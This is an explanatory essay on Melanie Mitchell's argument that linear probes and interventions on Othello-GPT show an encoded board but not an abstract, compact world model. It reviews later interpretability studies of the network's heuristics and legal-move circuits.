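# Melanie Mitchell's objection to reading Othello-GPT probes as evidence of a world model

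## What Mitchell argues, and what she means by a world model

Othello-GPT is a small neural network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) reports that the network was trained only on lists of moves, yet the board position could be read from its activations, the numbers it computes internally. Many researchers took this as evidence that language models, which learn from text in much the same way, build models of the world that the text describes. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, disputes this inference in a two-part essay published on 13 February 2025 in her newsletter, *AI: A Guide for Thinking Humans*. She accepts that the network encodes the board, but argues that the encoding may rest on many local rules of thumb rather than the kind of compact, adaptable model that a person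 who knows the game can draw on. The two kinds of system could perform equally well on ordinary games but differently on an unusual one.

### The game and the network

In Othello, two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board that starts with two discs of each colour in the centre. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs change colour. Suppose White holds E4 and Black holds E5. If Black plays E3, the disc on E4 is between two black discs, so it turns black. White can reply at D3, which traps the black disc on D4 and turns it white. The game ends when neither player can move, and whoever has more discs wins.

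Othello is a useful test because discs get flipped. A list of moves directly shows which squares have discs on them, but not who owns each disc, because a disc can change owner several times after it is placed. The legal moves depend on who owns which discs. Li and colleagues also wanted a game with simpler rules than chess but far too many possible sequences to memorise.

Othello-GPT is a tiny transformer, the type of network used in today's large language models (LLMs), with 8 layers and about 25 million parameters. Its vocabulary has 60 "words", one for each square except the four that are occupied at the start. Given the opening moves of a game, it assigns a probability to every possible next move, and training adjusts its parameters to raise the probability of the move actually played. The input doesn't specify that there is a board, that C4 is next to B4, or that two players are taking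 turns.

Li and colleagues trained two versions of Othello-GPT. For the championship model, they collected about 140,000 tournament games from two websites, in which the players were presumably trying to win, and held out a fifth for validation. For the synthetic model, they generated 20 million games of random legal moves. They then tested both models on games neither had seen, checking at each move whether the model's top-ranked choice was legal. The synthetic model's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time and the championship model's 5.17%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy of the network.

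To test whether the synthetic model had simply memorised its games, the researchers trained another copy on 20 million games from which they had removed every game that opens with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of the game tree, but the new copy still erred only 0.02% of the time, so recall of whole sequences cannot be the explanation. The result leaves open what the network does instead, which is the subject of Mitchell's objection.

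### Four conditions and a spectrum

Before turning to world models, Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, describes older systems that got the right answers for the wrong reasons. One network learned to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant, and did well on photographs like those in its training data. Its makers noticed that it tended to call a lesion malignant when the picture included a ruler, because rulers tended to appear with malignant lesions in the training photographs. Another system became very good at the video game Breakout, but its performance collapsed when researchers shifted the paddle vertically by a few pixels. Both systems relied on heuristics in Mitchell's sense, which work on the training data but have little to do with lesions or paddles as such.

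LLMs are much less brittle than this, and Mitchell considers three possible explanations. They may have more or less memorised their training text and retrieve it approximately, as Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University and Yann LeCun, then at Meta, have argued. They may have learned shortcuts that are still brittle but far more numerous and detailed than the old ones. Or they may have something like the robust models that people use. Researchers were split on the broader question of whether a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense, with about half agreeing in a 2022 survey of the language-processing field. Mitchell suspects that Othello-GPT learned shortcuts.

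"World model" has no agreed definition, so she quotes three from the literature. One asks only for "internal representations that simulate aspects of the external world". Another wants representations that preserve the causal structure of an environment, as far as the agent's tasks require it. The most demanding adds that they must capture real entities, relations and processes at an abstract level, in "algorithmically efficient forms", and must support behaviour. From these she draws four conditions:

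- **Causal:** the model captures something about what makes things happen, where a large set of statistical associations would not.
- **Abstract:** it is compressed, and leaves out detail that does not matter.
- **Efficient:** the agent can get answers from it without much work.
- **Relevant:** it bears on the tasks that the agent performs.

Mitchell notes that reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by acting, defines a world model more formally, as a learned system that takes the current state and an action and computes something from which one can predict the next state. Under this definition, it doesn't matter whether the prediction comes from one compact rule or many small ones, so her objection would have little force against anyone who meant only this by "world model".

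She also uses a spectrum from Jacob Andreas of MIT, who ranks world models by the questions they can answer, and she illustrates it with the solar system.

| Kind of model | For the solar system | A question it helps with | A question beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-up table | A fixed list of stored answers | Any question on the list | Any question not on the list |
| Map | A flat picture of the planets | Which planet is closest to the Sun? | If Mercury and Earth line up at noon today, where will they be at noon tomorrow? |
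| Orrery | A mechanical model with moving planets | Where will the planets be, relative to each other, later in their orbits? | How would Earth's orbit change if the Sun were 5% heavier? |
| Simulator | A detailed simulation of gravity | What would a heavier Sun do? | Depends on how detailed the simulation is |

All of these are tools that someone has to use. Mitchell thinks we still poorly understand what acts as the user when the model is inside a brain or a network. She places the geometry of word meanings that language models learn at the level of a map, and their ability to track who is doing what in a story at the level of an orrery. She knows of little evidence for simulators. She also says that an encoding of the Othello board that is updated as the game proceeds would be like an orrery.

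### The argument

The case that Mitchell builds in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025) runs as follows.

1. The first evidence did not persuade her. To recover the board, Li and colleagues needed nonlinear probes, separate classifiers powerful enough that the credit might belong to the probe and not to Othello-GPT.
2. She changed her mind when Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, and collaborators got much simpler linear probes to work by labelling discs "mine" and "yours" in place of black and white. Mitchell and some collaborators tried to disprove the result and failed.
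3. She therefore accepts that the encoding is causal and relevant. When Nanda's group altered the activations that encode the board, the network's predicted moves changed to match, so the network does use the encoding for its task.
4. She denies that anyone has established the other two conditions. That the representation is abstract and efficient, the sort of thing a person would use to imagine a game and reason about it, "remains to be shown".
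5. She has a reason to suspect that it is neither. In mid-2024 a group of students in a training programme that Nanda had created reported that the network seems to work out the board from many separate rules, each tied to a small part of it. If they are right, Othello-GPT is closer to Ptolemy's epicycles than to an orrery: mostly accurate, but awkward to use and hard to adapt to, say, a 10×10 board.
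6. Her conclusion about LLMs is cautious. Claims that they have abstract world models are "not yet supported by strong evidence". Small transformers that learn chess, mazes or Othello offer some evidence for such models and some against.

The objection has a weaker and a stronger form. The weaker form is that nobody has shown the encoding to be abstract. This is a point about the burden of proof, and it would hold even if the students turned out to be wrong. The stronger form, that Othello-GPT runs on a bag of heuristics, is a claim about the network and depends on the students' report, which Mitchell is careful to call a conjecture.

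Mitchell's conditions are less clear-cut than they look, because "causal" has a different meaning in each part. In Part 1, it describes what a model represents. In Part 2, an encoding is called causal because changing it changes the output, and a representation can pass that test without capturing any causes in the world. For example, covering the ruler may well change the lesion classifier's answer, yet rulers do not cause cancer. Othello-GPT is a stronger case because the rules of Othello make the legal moves depend on the board. The patchwork of rules that the students found concerns a separate matter, which is how each move changes the board.

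The word "efficient" raises a similar difficulty. Mitchell explains that linear probes matter because they are so simple. If one can recover the board, the network must encode the board in an easily decoded form that can be used to answer questions, as an orrery can. Linear probes did recover the board, so the encoding is efficient in at least one sense, because finding out what is on a given square takes very little computation. But nobody had shown that the network has an efficient way of working out the board, or that the encoding helps with any question other than what is on which square.

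The 10×10 board is a demanding test of abstraction by the standard of Mitchell's own spectrum of world models, since an orrery can't show the effect of a heavier Sun either. A network that could apply its knowledge of Othello to a larger board would work more like a simulator. Whether it is fair to ask for that depends on how much proponents of the world-model reading have claimed.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that a network which learns to predict the next word acquires "a compressed, abstract, usable representation" of the world, including people's hopes and motivations. Mitchell's demand for abstraction is fair against Sutskever, because he claimed that the representation is abstract. In Part 2, she mentions two prominent researchers who were impressed by the original Othello paper, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah and Google Brain co-founder Andrew Ng, though it had not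 impressed her. Someone who concludes from Othello-GPT only that a network can learn to track a hidden state from sequences alone is claiming much less than Sutskever, and Mitchell accepts that claim.

Mitchell thinks that humans probably mix heuristics with abstract models, but that we cannot store nearly as many specific rules as a large network can. She speculates that limited working memory, slow processing, scarce energy and a changing world force people to find models that generalise, while a network with parameters to spare is under less pressure to do so. She suggests that constraining and challenging machines in similar ways might make them more abstract.

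### What she has said since

Mitchell has returned to the subject of world models several times since February 2025. Her position on language models has hardly changed, and her position on Othello-GPT has, if anything, become firmer.

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) discuss emergence, the appearance of new large-scale properties in systems with many parts. They want to reserve the word for cases where a network forms a new, coarser description of its data and this description helps to explain what it can do. They call Othello-GPT a "possible example", but repeat the caveat about heuristics and say there was "only weak evidence" that the board representation was responsible for the network's legal moves. Mitchell had counted this as shown a few months earlier. The paper reports no new experiment that would explain the weaker assessment, and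 because it has three authors, it is hard to know whose judgement this was. According to Mitchell's list of publications, the paper came out in a Royal Society journal in 2026.

Mitchell's keynote at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, which she wrote up as *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, applies the same distinction to much larger systems. Her group gave three reasoning models, among them OpenAI's o3, puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids, and asked for both the answer and the rule. When the models' answers were correct, the stated rule was the intended one about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. The models' other rules tended to rely on surface details, such as the numbers that stood for colours. Here too, a correct output could come from something less abstract than what a person would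 use, although Mitchell notes that the rule a model states is only rough evidence of how it got its answer.

In March 2026 Mitchell told Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, that making sense of the world and dealing with novelty takes a world model or a collection of them, and that she did not think LLMs "yet have that kind of capacity". That June, she returned to Sutskever's claim in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. She wrote that LLMs' bizarre errors and failures to generalise suggest that whatever world models they have, if any, "are not like ours". This behavioural evidence supports her claim that LLMs differ from people better than it supports her doubt that they have world models at all. She points out that Sutskever has since said that these models generalise "dramatically worse than people".

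By the summer she was more willing to admit that her own standard is hard to apply. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), a podcast recorded in July, the host reminded her of a remark from about five years earlier that AI systems could not transfer their brilliance beyond the domain they were trained on. She replied that she no longer knew how to talk about transfer "when something's been trained on everything", least of all in mathematics. She also said that AI systems contain emergent computations that are hard to find, and that she hoped researchers who study the inner workings of networks would learn to find them. The problem with judging transfer does not arise for Othello-GPT, because Li and colleagues know exactly which games they trained it on and can tell when a game is new to it.

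## What probes and interventions show

Mitchell's first doubt about Othello-GPT was that the probe, a separate classifier, might be computing the board state from the model's activations instead of finding it already represented there. Whether it does depends on how much computation a probe can perform.

### How a probe reads the board

After each move, every layer of Othello-GPT produces a list of 512 numbers, *x*. Li and colleagues recorded *x* at many points in many games, along with the true board, which a short program can work out from the moves. For each square, they trained a probe to predict from *x* whether the square was black, white or empty. They used 80% of the examples for training and measured errors on the rest. Training the probes did not change Othello-GPT.

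The simplest kind of probe is linear:

softmax(*Wx*)

*W* is a table of weights, with 512 weights for each of the three possible answers. For each answer, the probe multiplies each number in *x* by its weight and adds up the results to get a score. Softmax then turns the three scores into probabilities. Because a linear probe computes its scores only by weighting and adding, it can't apply a condition, such as counting one number only when another is high.

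A nonlinear probe has an extra step:

softmax(*W*₁ ReLU(*W*₂*x*))

*W*₂ produces a set of intermediate sums, ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, and *W*₁ weights the results and adds them. Because an intermediate sum counts only when it is positive, this probe can apply conditions, and with enough intermediate sums it can learn very complicated functions.

On the synthetic model, the linear probes had an error rate of at least 20% at every layer, not much better than their 27–29% on a randomly initialised network. The nonlinear probes did far better, with an error rate of 11.3% at the first layer and 1.7% at layer 7. On the championship model, their lowest error rate was 9.4%.

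Even the nonlinear probes did not find something exactly like a physical board. Probes of moderate size were most accurate some time after a square's contents had changed, and less accurate just after the change and much later. Li and colleagues interpret the lower accuracy as initial uncertainty and later forgetting.

### Could the probe be doing the work?

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell considers the possibility that the activations contain only a compressed record of the moves, not the board state. A sufficiently powerful nonlinear probe could decode that record and itself compute the board state. Training would help the probe do this because it uses the true board states, which Othello-GPT never receives.

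Results from a randomly initialised network partly address the worry that the probe itself works out the board. That network's activations also carry information about the moves, scrambled by random weights, yet the nonlinear probe got 26.2% of squares wrong at layer 7. So a probe of this kind can't recover the board from just any record of the game. But training might give Othello-GPT a record that is easier to decode, perhaps with the moves already sorted by player, and the probe might then compute the board from it. Li and colleagues also found that probes with more hidden units were more accurate, as one would expect if the probe did part of the computation.

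A more direct test is to give the probe the moves themselves. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) did this in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*. They trained a network the size of Othello-GPT on 18 million random games and scored each probe by the share of errors it removed, compared with always guessing the most common content of each square.

| What the probe receives | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
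|---|---|---|
| The list of moves | 0.792 | 0.809 |
| Activations of an untrained network | 0.577 | 0.583 |
| Activations of the trained network | 0.975 | 0.976 |

The nonlinear probe, given a complete record of the game's moves, made more than seven times as many errors as a linear probe given the trained network's activations. A larger probe might do better with the moves, but this one had the same shape as those of Li and colleagues. For probes of that size, the network must be doing most of the computation that turns moves into a board.

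### Why "mine" and "yours" matter

The linear probes in the table are more accurate than the original ones because they use different labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) introduced this change in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They used the same linear formula on the synthetic model that Li and colleagues had trained, but labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty". Accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.5%.

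Suppose the network stores a positive number for a square if the disc there belongs to the player about to move, and a negative number if it belongs to the opponent. Black opens at E3. It is now White's turn, so the number for E3 is negative. White replies at D3, which leaves the disc on E3 black. It is now Black's turn, so the number for E3 becomes positive, even though the disc hasn't changed colour.

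A linear probe for "black" has to give that number a fixed weight. If the weight is positive, the number counts towards "black" after White's reply but against it after Black's opening, and a negative weight has the opposite problem. A linear probe for "mine" only needs the sign. A nonlinear probe can recover the colour by combining the sign with whose turn it is, which may be how the original nonlinear probes succeeded. (Mitchell uses "mine" for the player who has just moved, but this only swaps the two names.)

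The relative labels also suit the task because they let the network use the same calculation for both players. If every disc on a board changed colour, White's legal moves would be the moves that had been legal for Black. The encoding is a small abstraction in Mitchell's sense, because it leaves out a detail that doesn't affect which moves are legal.

An accuracy of 99.5% sounds overwhelming, but much of an Othello board is easy to guess. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how much by building a baseline board on which no disc ever flips, so that each disc stays with the player who placed it. A classifier that received this board, along with the timing of the moves, got about 81% of squares right under the relative labels. On occupied squares alone it got 65%. Garg then calculated how much of the remaining gap a probe closes:

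(probe accuracy − baseline accuracy) / (1 − baseline accuracy)

In Garg's replication, the linear probe for "mine" and "yours" scored almost 99%, closing 92% of the gap. Under the black and white labels, the nonlinear probe closed only 45%, and the linear probe scored below the baseline. The relabelled linear result is therefore strong evidence that the network keeps track of flips, whereas the original gave none. Nanda and colleagues also found that a linear probe could identify which discs the latest move had flipped.

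Garg points out that a baseline that estimated flips with heuristics would score higher and leave a smaller gap. This matters for Mitchell's objection because a network that estimated flips with hundreds of local rules could beat the no-flip baseline as easily as one that applied the game's actual rule.

Researchers trained seven language models, including GPT-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on Othello moves. They concluded that all seven had learned the layout of the board and that the models' learned features were very similar.

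### Changing the board inside the network

A network could encode the board perfectly without using that encoding to make its predictions. Brodjian and colleagues created such a case by training a network on a version of Othello without flips. Under those rules every game fills the same checkerboard, so a disc's colour depends only on its square. Linear probes recovered the board without error, even from an untrained network, but changing the encoded colour of a disc had almost no effect on the trained network's predictions.

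To find out whether Othello-GPT uses its encoding, Li and colleagues intervened on it:

1. They gave the network part of a game and used the nonlinear probe to read the board.
2. They chose a target board that differed in one square, for example with a black disc on E6 in place of a white one.
3. They adjusted the activations for the latest move in small steps until the probe read the target board. Each step replaced *x* with *x* − α ∂*L*/∂*x*, where *L* measures how far the probe's reading is from the target and α sets the size of the step.
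4. They repeated the adjustment at every later layer. In one example that they show, the layer after the first adjustment had changed the disc back, since it also drew on activations from earlier moves that they had not altered.
5. They compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the target board, and counted both the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it missed.

The experiment covered 1,000 cases in which the target board could arise in a legal game and 1,000 in which it could not. Without an intervention, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors on the reachable boards, because they still fitted the original position. The intervention cut this to 0.12. On the unreachable boards, it cut the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have got its answers for the unreachable boards by recalling a similar position from training.

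Li and colleagues also used interventions to find which squares affect a given prediction. They changed the squares one at a time and recorded how far the probability of the predicted move fell. For the synthetic model, the squares that mattered were almost always those that made the move legal. For the championship model, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned something about strategy.

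Linear probes make the intervention much simpler. Nanda and colleagues took the direction their probe learned for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at a given square and added it to the activations at each layer. This cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10 when they flipped a disc, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased one. Late in the game, the network sometimes computes its moves before the full board can be read from its activations, but the same intervention on 1,000 endgames still left an average of 0.112 errors.

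These results establish that Othello-GPT uses the encoded board to choose its moves, as Mitchell accepts, but not how it computes that board. An intervention overwrites the result of the computation, so it would succeed whether the network had followed one compact procedure or combined the outputs of many local rules.

Later work comes closer to testing whether the encoding is compressed. Brodjian and colleagues trained a separate network, called an inverse map, to turn a board into activations. They then replaced Othello-GPT's activations for the latest move at a single layer with ones generated from an edited board alone. If the later layers needed other details of the game's history, this should have ruined the predictions, but in standard Othello it worked about as well as the probe-based edits. Both the inverse map and edits with the linear probe worked best after the fourth and fifth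 of the eight layers, and failed from the sixth onwards. The researchers conclude that the network compresses the game's history into a board about halfway through its layers, and computes the legal moves from that board.

They also changed the rules. In two of their variants, a player may place a disc next to any disc of their own colour, without having to trap anything. The editing scores below run from −1, where the predictions fit the original board, to +1, where they fit the edited one.

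| Rules | Reading the board (linear probe) | Editing with the linear probe | Editing with the inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.81 |
| Adjacent placement, with flips | 0.947 | +0.35 | +0.66 |
| Adjacent placement, no flips | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flips | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.93 |

Probes can easily read the board from the network under every set of rules, but interventions that edit it become harder as the rules become simpler. Brodjian and colleagues suggest that a network only has to keep the smallest summary of the past that lets it predict well. Under the standard rules, few summaries simpler than the board would be enough, while simpler rules may allow shortcuts. This fits Mitchell's speculation that machines form more abstract models when something forces them to.

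However, a failed edit does not prove that the network lacks a usable board, because the network may encode the board differently from move to move. With adjacent placement and no flips, the inverse map reached +0.86 when the researchers trained it only on positions from the same point in the game as the edit.

Each of these interventions tests a single next-move prediction. Mitchell compares an updated board to an orrery, a mechanical model that can be set to a new position and then run forwards. Othello-GPT instead works from the list of moves, which an edit to its latest activations doesn't change. Brodjian and colleagues could make an edit last over several moves, but only by rewriting the history as well.

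### A definition that Othello-GPT can meet

In July 2025, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, three of the researchers behind the original experiment, proposed a less demanding definition of "world model" than Mitchell's. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* defines a world model as a simplified state of the world that a simple function can read from a network's activations. The three researchers had seen heated arguments in which it was unclear what people disagreed about, and they wanted criteria that experiments could test.

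Their definition comes down to one equation:

φ(*w*) = *g*(*f*₁(α(*w*)))

For Othello, *w* is the actual game and α turns it into a list of moves. The first part of the network, *f*₁, turns that list into activations, and the probe *g* computes a board from them. On the other side of the equation, φ maps the actual game to the contents of each square. The network contains a world model if the two boards match, at least approximately, and if both φ and *g* are simple (a linear probe counts as simple).

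Since this alone would let in trivial cases, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add further conditions:

- **Learned:** no equally simple function can read the same state directly from the input.
- **Emergent:** no equally simple function can read it from the output, so that learning the state was not already part of the task.
- **Causal:** the state helps to determine some aspect of what the network does.

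Othello-GPT has a good claim to a world model that is learned, emergent and causal. Linear probes recover the board much less accurately from the list of moves than from the trained network's activations, so the network appears to have learned to represent the board. Different boards can have the same legal moves, which suggests that the world model is emergent. The interventions show that it is causal.

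Li, Viégas and Wattenberg deliberately leave out two other requirements. They count representing the current state as enough, so a network need not be able to simulate the effects of actions. They compare this to the "map" level of Andreas's spectrum, one step below the orrery. They also don't treat perfect behaviour as the test. A program could predict every next board in noughts and crosses from a look-up table of move sequences, and they think it would be unhelpful to say such a program had a model of the game.

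Othello-GPT can meet this definition without meeting Mitchell's. The definition requires φ and *g* to be simple, but it doesn't limit the complexity of *f*₁, the part of the network that turns moves into an encoded board. *f*₁ could consist of thousands of local rules, each sometimes wrong, whose combined votes nearly always give the right board. A linear probe could still read that board, and interventions on it could still change the network's moves. But the network's method for computing the board would be neither compact nor easy to adapt, which is what Mitchell suspects.

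Even if *f*₁ turns out to be compact, whether the system can adapt is a separate question. In *Map Users and Mapmakers*, Wu (2026) imagines two systems with the same map and the same method of finding routes. They answer every question about the map identically, so no such question can reveal that only one of them can draw a new map from reports about a different place. Likewise, any number of successful interventions on an 8×8 board would not show whether Othello-GPT could learn to track a 10×10 one.

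In an appendix, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept that Othello-GPT uses "a variety of brittle heuristics" in its predictions as well as an internal world model, and suggest that many networks may combine the two. They therefore disagree with Mitchell partly about what counts as a "world model". But her conjecture goes further than their concession, because it is about how the network works out the board itself.

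## What analysis of the network's inner workings shows

Mitchell's suspicion about how Othello-GPT computes the board rests mainly on an interim report that four researchers in Neel Nanda's training programme posted online in mid-2024. They studied how the network gets from a list of moves to a board and how it gets from the board to the legal moves, and concluded that it does both with many local rules. The rules they found for working out the board are sometimes wrong, but those for working out the legal moves are close to exact.

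Each layer of Othello-GPT has eight attention heads, which bring information from earlier moves to the current one, followed by 2,048 neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the activations and, if the sum is high enough, "fires", changing the activations in a way specific to that neuron. Researchers can use linear probes to find which change in the activations means "C4 is mine", then look for the neurons that produce or counteract that change.

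### From moves to a board

Identifying empty squares is the easy part, because a square stays occupied once someone has played on it, so the network only has to register which moves have appeared. Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer do this. A probe that distinguished only empty squares from occupied ones was right 76.8% of the time before those heads acted and 98.9% afterwards. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, one of the students' working notes, traces the same mechanism for individual squares.

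Ownership is harder, because it depends on flips. A second note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, starts from a single square, C4, early in one game. After layer 0 (the students count from 0 to 7), the probe gave about equal odds that the disc there belonged to either player. After layer 1, it correctly assigned the disc to the opponent. Several neurons contributed to the change, and the most thoroughly traced of them, neuron 421 in layer 1, follows this rule:

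*If A4 is the latest move, and B4 and C4 have discs on them, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's.*

"The opponent" is the player who has just moved, since the labels are relative to whoever moves next. A4 is on the edge of the board, and the other three squares run in a line from it towards the centre. Suppose Black plays A4 when White holds B4 and C4 and Black holds D4. The move traps both white discs, so Black now holds the whole line and the rule is right. The rule need not check that D4 is occupied, because D4 is one of the four squares that start with discs.

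But Black might have played A4 to trap discs along the edge or a diagonal, leaving a white disc on C4. The rule checks only whether B4 and C4 are occupied, not by which color, so it wrongly marks the white disc as black.

The note traces how the network checks B4:

1. When A4 is the latest move, neuron 260 in layer 0 fires and pushes neuron 421 to fire too.
2. Neuron 377, also in layer 0, pushes the other way, strongly enough to keep neuron 421 silent.
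3. If B4 appeared earlier in the game, three attention heads bring that information forward and silence neuron 377, which leaves neuron 421 free to fire.

The rule held across the 50 games examined in the note. In 13 of them, the opponent did not own both B4 and C4 after A4 was played. In six of these, at least one of the two squares was empty, and neuron 421 correctly did not fire. In the other seven, both squares were occupied but the player about to move owned at least one of them, and the neuron fired anyway. If A4 was played in all 50 games, the neuron fired in 44, and the opponent owned both B4 and C4 in 37 of those.

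Later layers corrected all seven mistakes. In one game, the probe assigned C4 to the wrong player at layer 2, was inconclusive at layer 3 and was correct at layer 4. In another, it was correct by layer 1. Every correction came by layer 4. The note does not identify the neurons responsible.

This is a heuristic in Mitchell's sense, but it is only one rule and accounts for just 20–25% of the change at C4 that led to its discovery. Two other neurons supplied about another 30% of what the layer's neurons contributed, and they also push several squares in the same line towards "the opponent's". The note's conjecture is that very many such rules add up to the whole board.

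The students had less direct evidence for that broader claim. When they applied a probe to every layer, its reading of many squares rose and fell repeatedly between layers 0 and 4, as one would expect if fallible rules were pushing it in different directions. But they had trained the probe only on layer 6, and they acknowledged that a separate probe for each layer might give different results. Nanda and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that networks of this general design tend to refine their answers from layer to layer, so gradual revision is weak evidence that a network uses any particular method.

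The students wrote that they "cannot rule out" that the network also learns a succinct algorithm, and that a bag of independent heuristics was their "best guess". They hoped to find the rules automatically and then use them to rebuild the network by hand. A rebuilt network that worked would be much stronger evidence than one traced rule.

A later experiment limits where the network could hold a second, more succinct model of the board. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) erased the probe's directions from the activations after layer 5 and trained a new probe on what remained. Accuracy fell from 99.4% with the original probe to 33% with the new one, no better than chance among three answers. The network therefore seems to have no other copy of the board that a linear probe could read. A succinct algorithm could still exist if it wrote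 its results to the same directions as the heuristics.

### From the board to the legal moves

The students listed every line of discs that makes a move legal by letting a player trap the opponent's discs. There are 1,036 of these patterns, 15 to 18 for each playable square. They then looked for neurons that fire when the board contains any of a group of patterns that all make the same move legal.

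To measure how well a neuron matched its group, they used the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is how often one of the patterns is present when the neuron fires. Recall is how often the neuron fires when one of the patterns is present. A neuron that fires exactly when one of the patterns is present scores 1.

Across 60,000 positions, 610 neurons scored above 0.99. Those in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2% of the patterns, and lowering the threshold to 0.9 raised the coverage to 90.6%. (The total of 1,036 includes 76 patterns for the four centre squares, where nobody can ever play, so the coverage of patterns that matter is probably higher.)

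These neurons are poor evidence that the network relies on heuristics. The legality rule is equivalent to a list of patterns, so any system that finds legal moves has to check for those patterns somehow. A neuron that scores above 0.99 is also far more reliable than the A4 rule.

The pattern neurons do support Mitchell's doubt about abstraction. A person knows one rule for the whole board, and that rule yields 1,036 patterns on an 8×8 board and 2,256 on a 10×10 one. If Othello-GPT has only a separate detector for each small group of patterns, it could not derive the 1,220 additional patterns on the larger board.

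The students also tested whether the network uses these neurons. Switching off pattern neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the corresponding move by an average of only 1.5%, possibly because several neurons detect the same pattern and the rest can make up for a missing one. In layer 7, switching them off raised the probability by an average of 15%, so these neurons normally make legal moves less probable. The students suggest that the layer 7 neurons even out the predictions, since every legal move was equally likely in the random training games.

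Better evidence of shortcuts comes from the second half of the game. For each position, Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which their probes got all 64 squares right with the first layer at which the network's top predictions were all legal. If the network always computed the full board before working out the legal moves, the probes should succeed at the earlier layer. From about move 30, the predictions were often all legal before the probes got the whole board right, and this became more common as the game went on.

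The network may not need every square to find the legal moves, so Nanda and colleagues repeated the comparison with only 90% of the board, and then with only the squares that make each move legal. The legal moves still sometimes came first. Late in the game, a growing share of the empty squares are legal moves, so the network may be able to find them by combining "this square is empty" with a simple cue, such as being surrounded by the player's own discs. But editing the encoded board still changes the network's moves in endgames. Nanda and colleagues propose that the network either has several methods for finding legal moves or makes a rough guess first and refines it with the board.

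The students found neurons that fire according to how many moves the players have made, almost regardless of which moves they were. The students suggest that the network uses these neurons to favour corners and edges late in the game, when moves there are more likely to be legal. Unlike the pattern neurons, these would be heuristics in the ordinary sense.

### Looking for rules automatically

Singh and colleagues, who include two of the students, took up the plan to automate the search. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict how strongly the neuron would fire, using up to four yes-or-no questions about the true board, the latest move or the discs it flipped. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. When the researchers replaced such neurons with their trees, the network still predicted legal moves well. When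 they removed the neurons instead, its performance fell sharply, especially for layers 5 and 6.

Singh and colleagues also switched off all the neurons that their trees linked to a given pattern at once, whereas the students had tested neurons individually. As a control, they used positions in which a different pattern made the same move legal. On the 48 squares outside the central 4×4 block, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34.4% of the target cases and 7.9% of the controls, so the neurons help to carry out the rules that the trees describe. But in most target cases the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, and Singh and colleagues infer that the network has other mechanisms they missed.

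Most of the neurons that the trees describe well are in layers 5 and 6, where the network has already computed most of the board state. This supports Mitchell less than it might seem to, because the stronger form of her objection concerns the earlier layers. The method may partly explain the difference between layers, since the trees receive the finished board as input and are therefore better suited to neurons that use the board than to neurons that help compute it.

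The paper also credits a 2025 analysis by Jim Maar with finding global "flip" circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to later ones. Singh and colleagues say these circuits are not rule-based and so fall outside their method. If that is right, single neurons with local rules are only part of how the network computes the board. The finding therefore weakens the students' account, but it does not establish the kind of model Mitchell has in mind, because a mechanism that spans the whole board need not be compact.

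Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, found the opposite trend across layers after training a new network on a smaller, 6×6 board. Because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, Zhang replaced each layer's neurons with a much larger set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. In layer 0, decision trees matched 58.1% of these units with an F1 above 0.99, but in layer 5 they matched only 1.8%.

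This fits the students' account of the early layers better, though some of the layer 0 units only register which move a player has just made. The two studies used different networks and thresholds, so they do not directly contradict each other. Zhang also found that 13–20% of the units stood for something that could not be expressed with the trees' list of questions. How rule-bound a network looks therefore depends partly on which questions the researchers include.

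### Was a neater method available?

A commenter on the students' report doubted that a transformer like Othello-GPT could work out the board in a much more algorithmic way. A person following a game keeps a board in mind and updates it after every move, but Othello-GPT can't reuse its finished board this way. It builds each board over several layers, and each layer can use only what the model has computed about earlier moves up to the same depth. The previous move's finished board therefore becomes available only when the current board is finished too.

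*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes the same constraint on transformers in general, citing the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist. Nanda and colleagues note that updating the Othello board one move at a time would take as many layers as the longest game has moves. The longest game has 60 moves, and Othello-GPT has eight layers.

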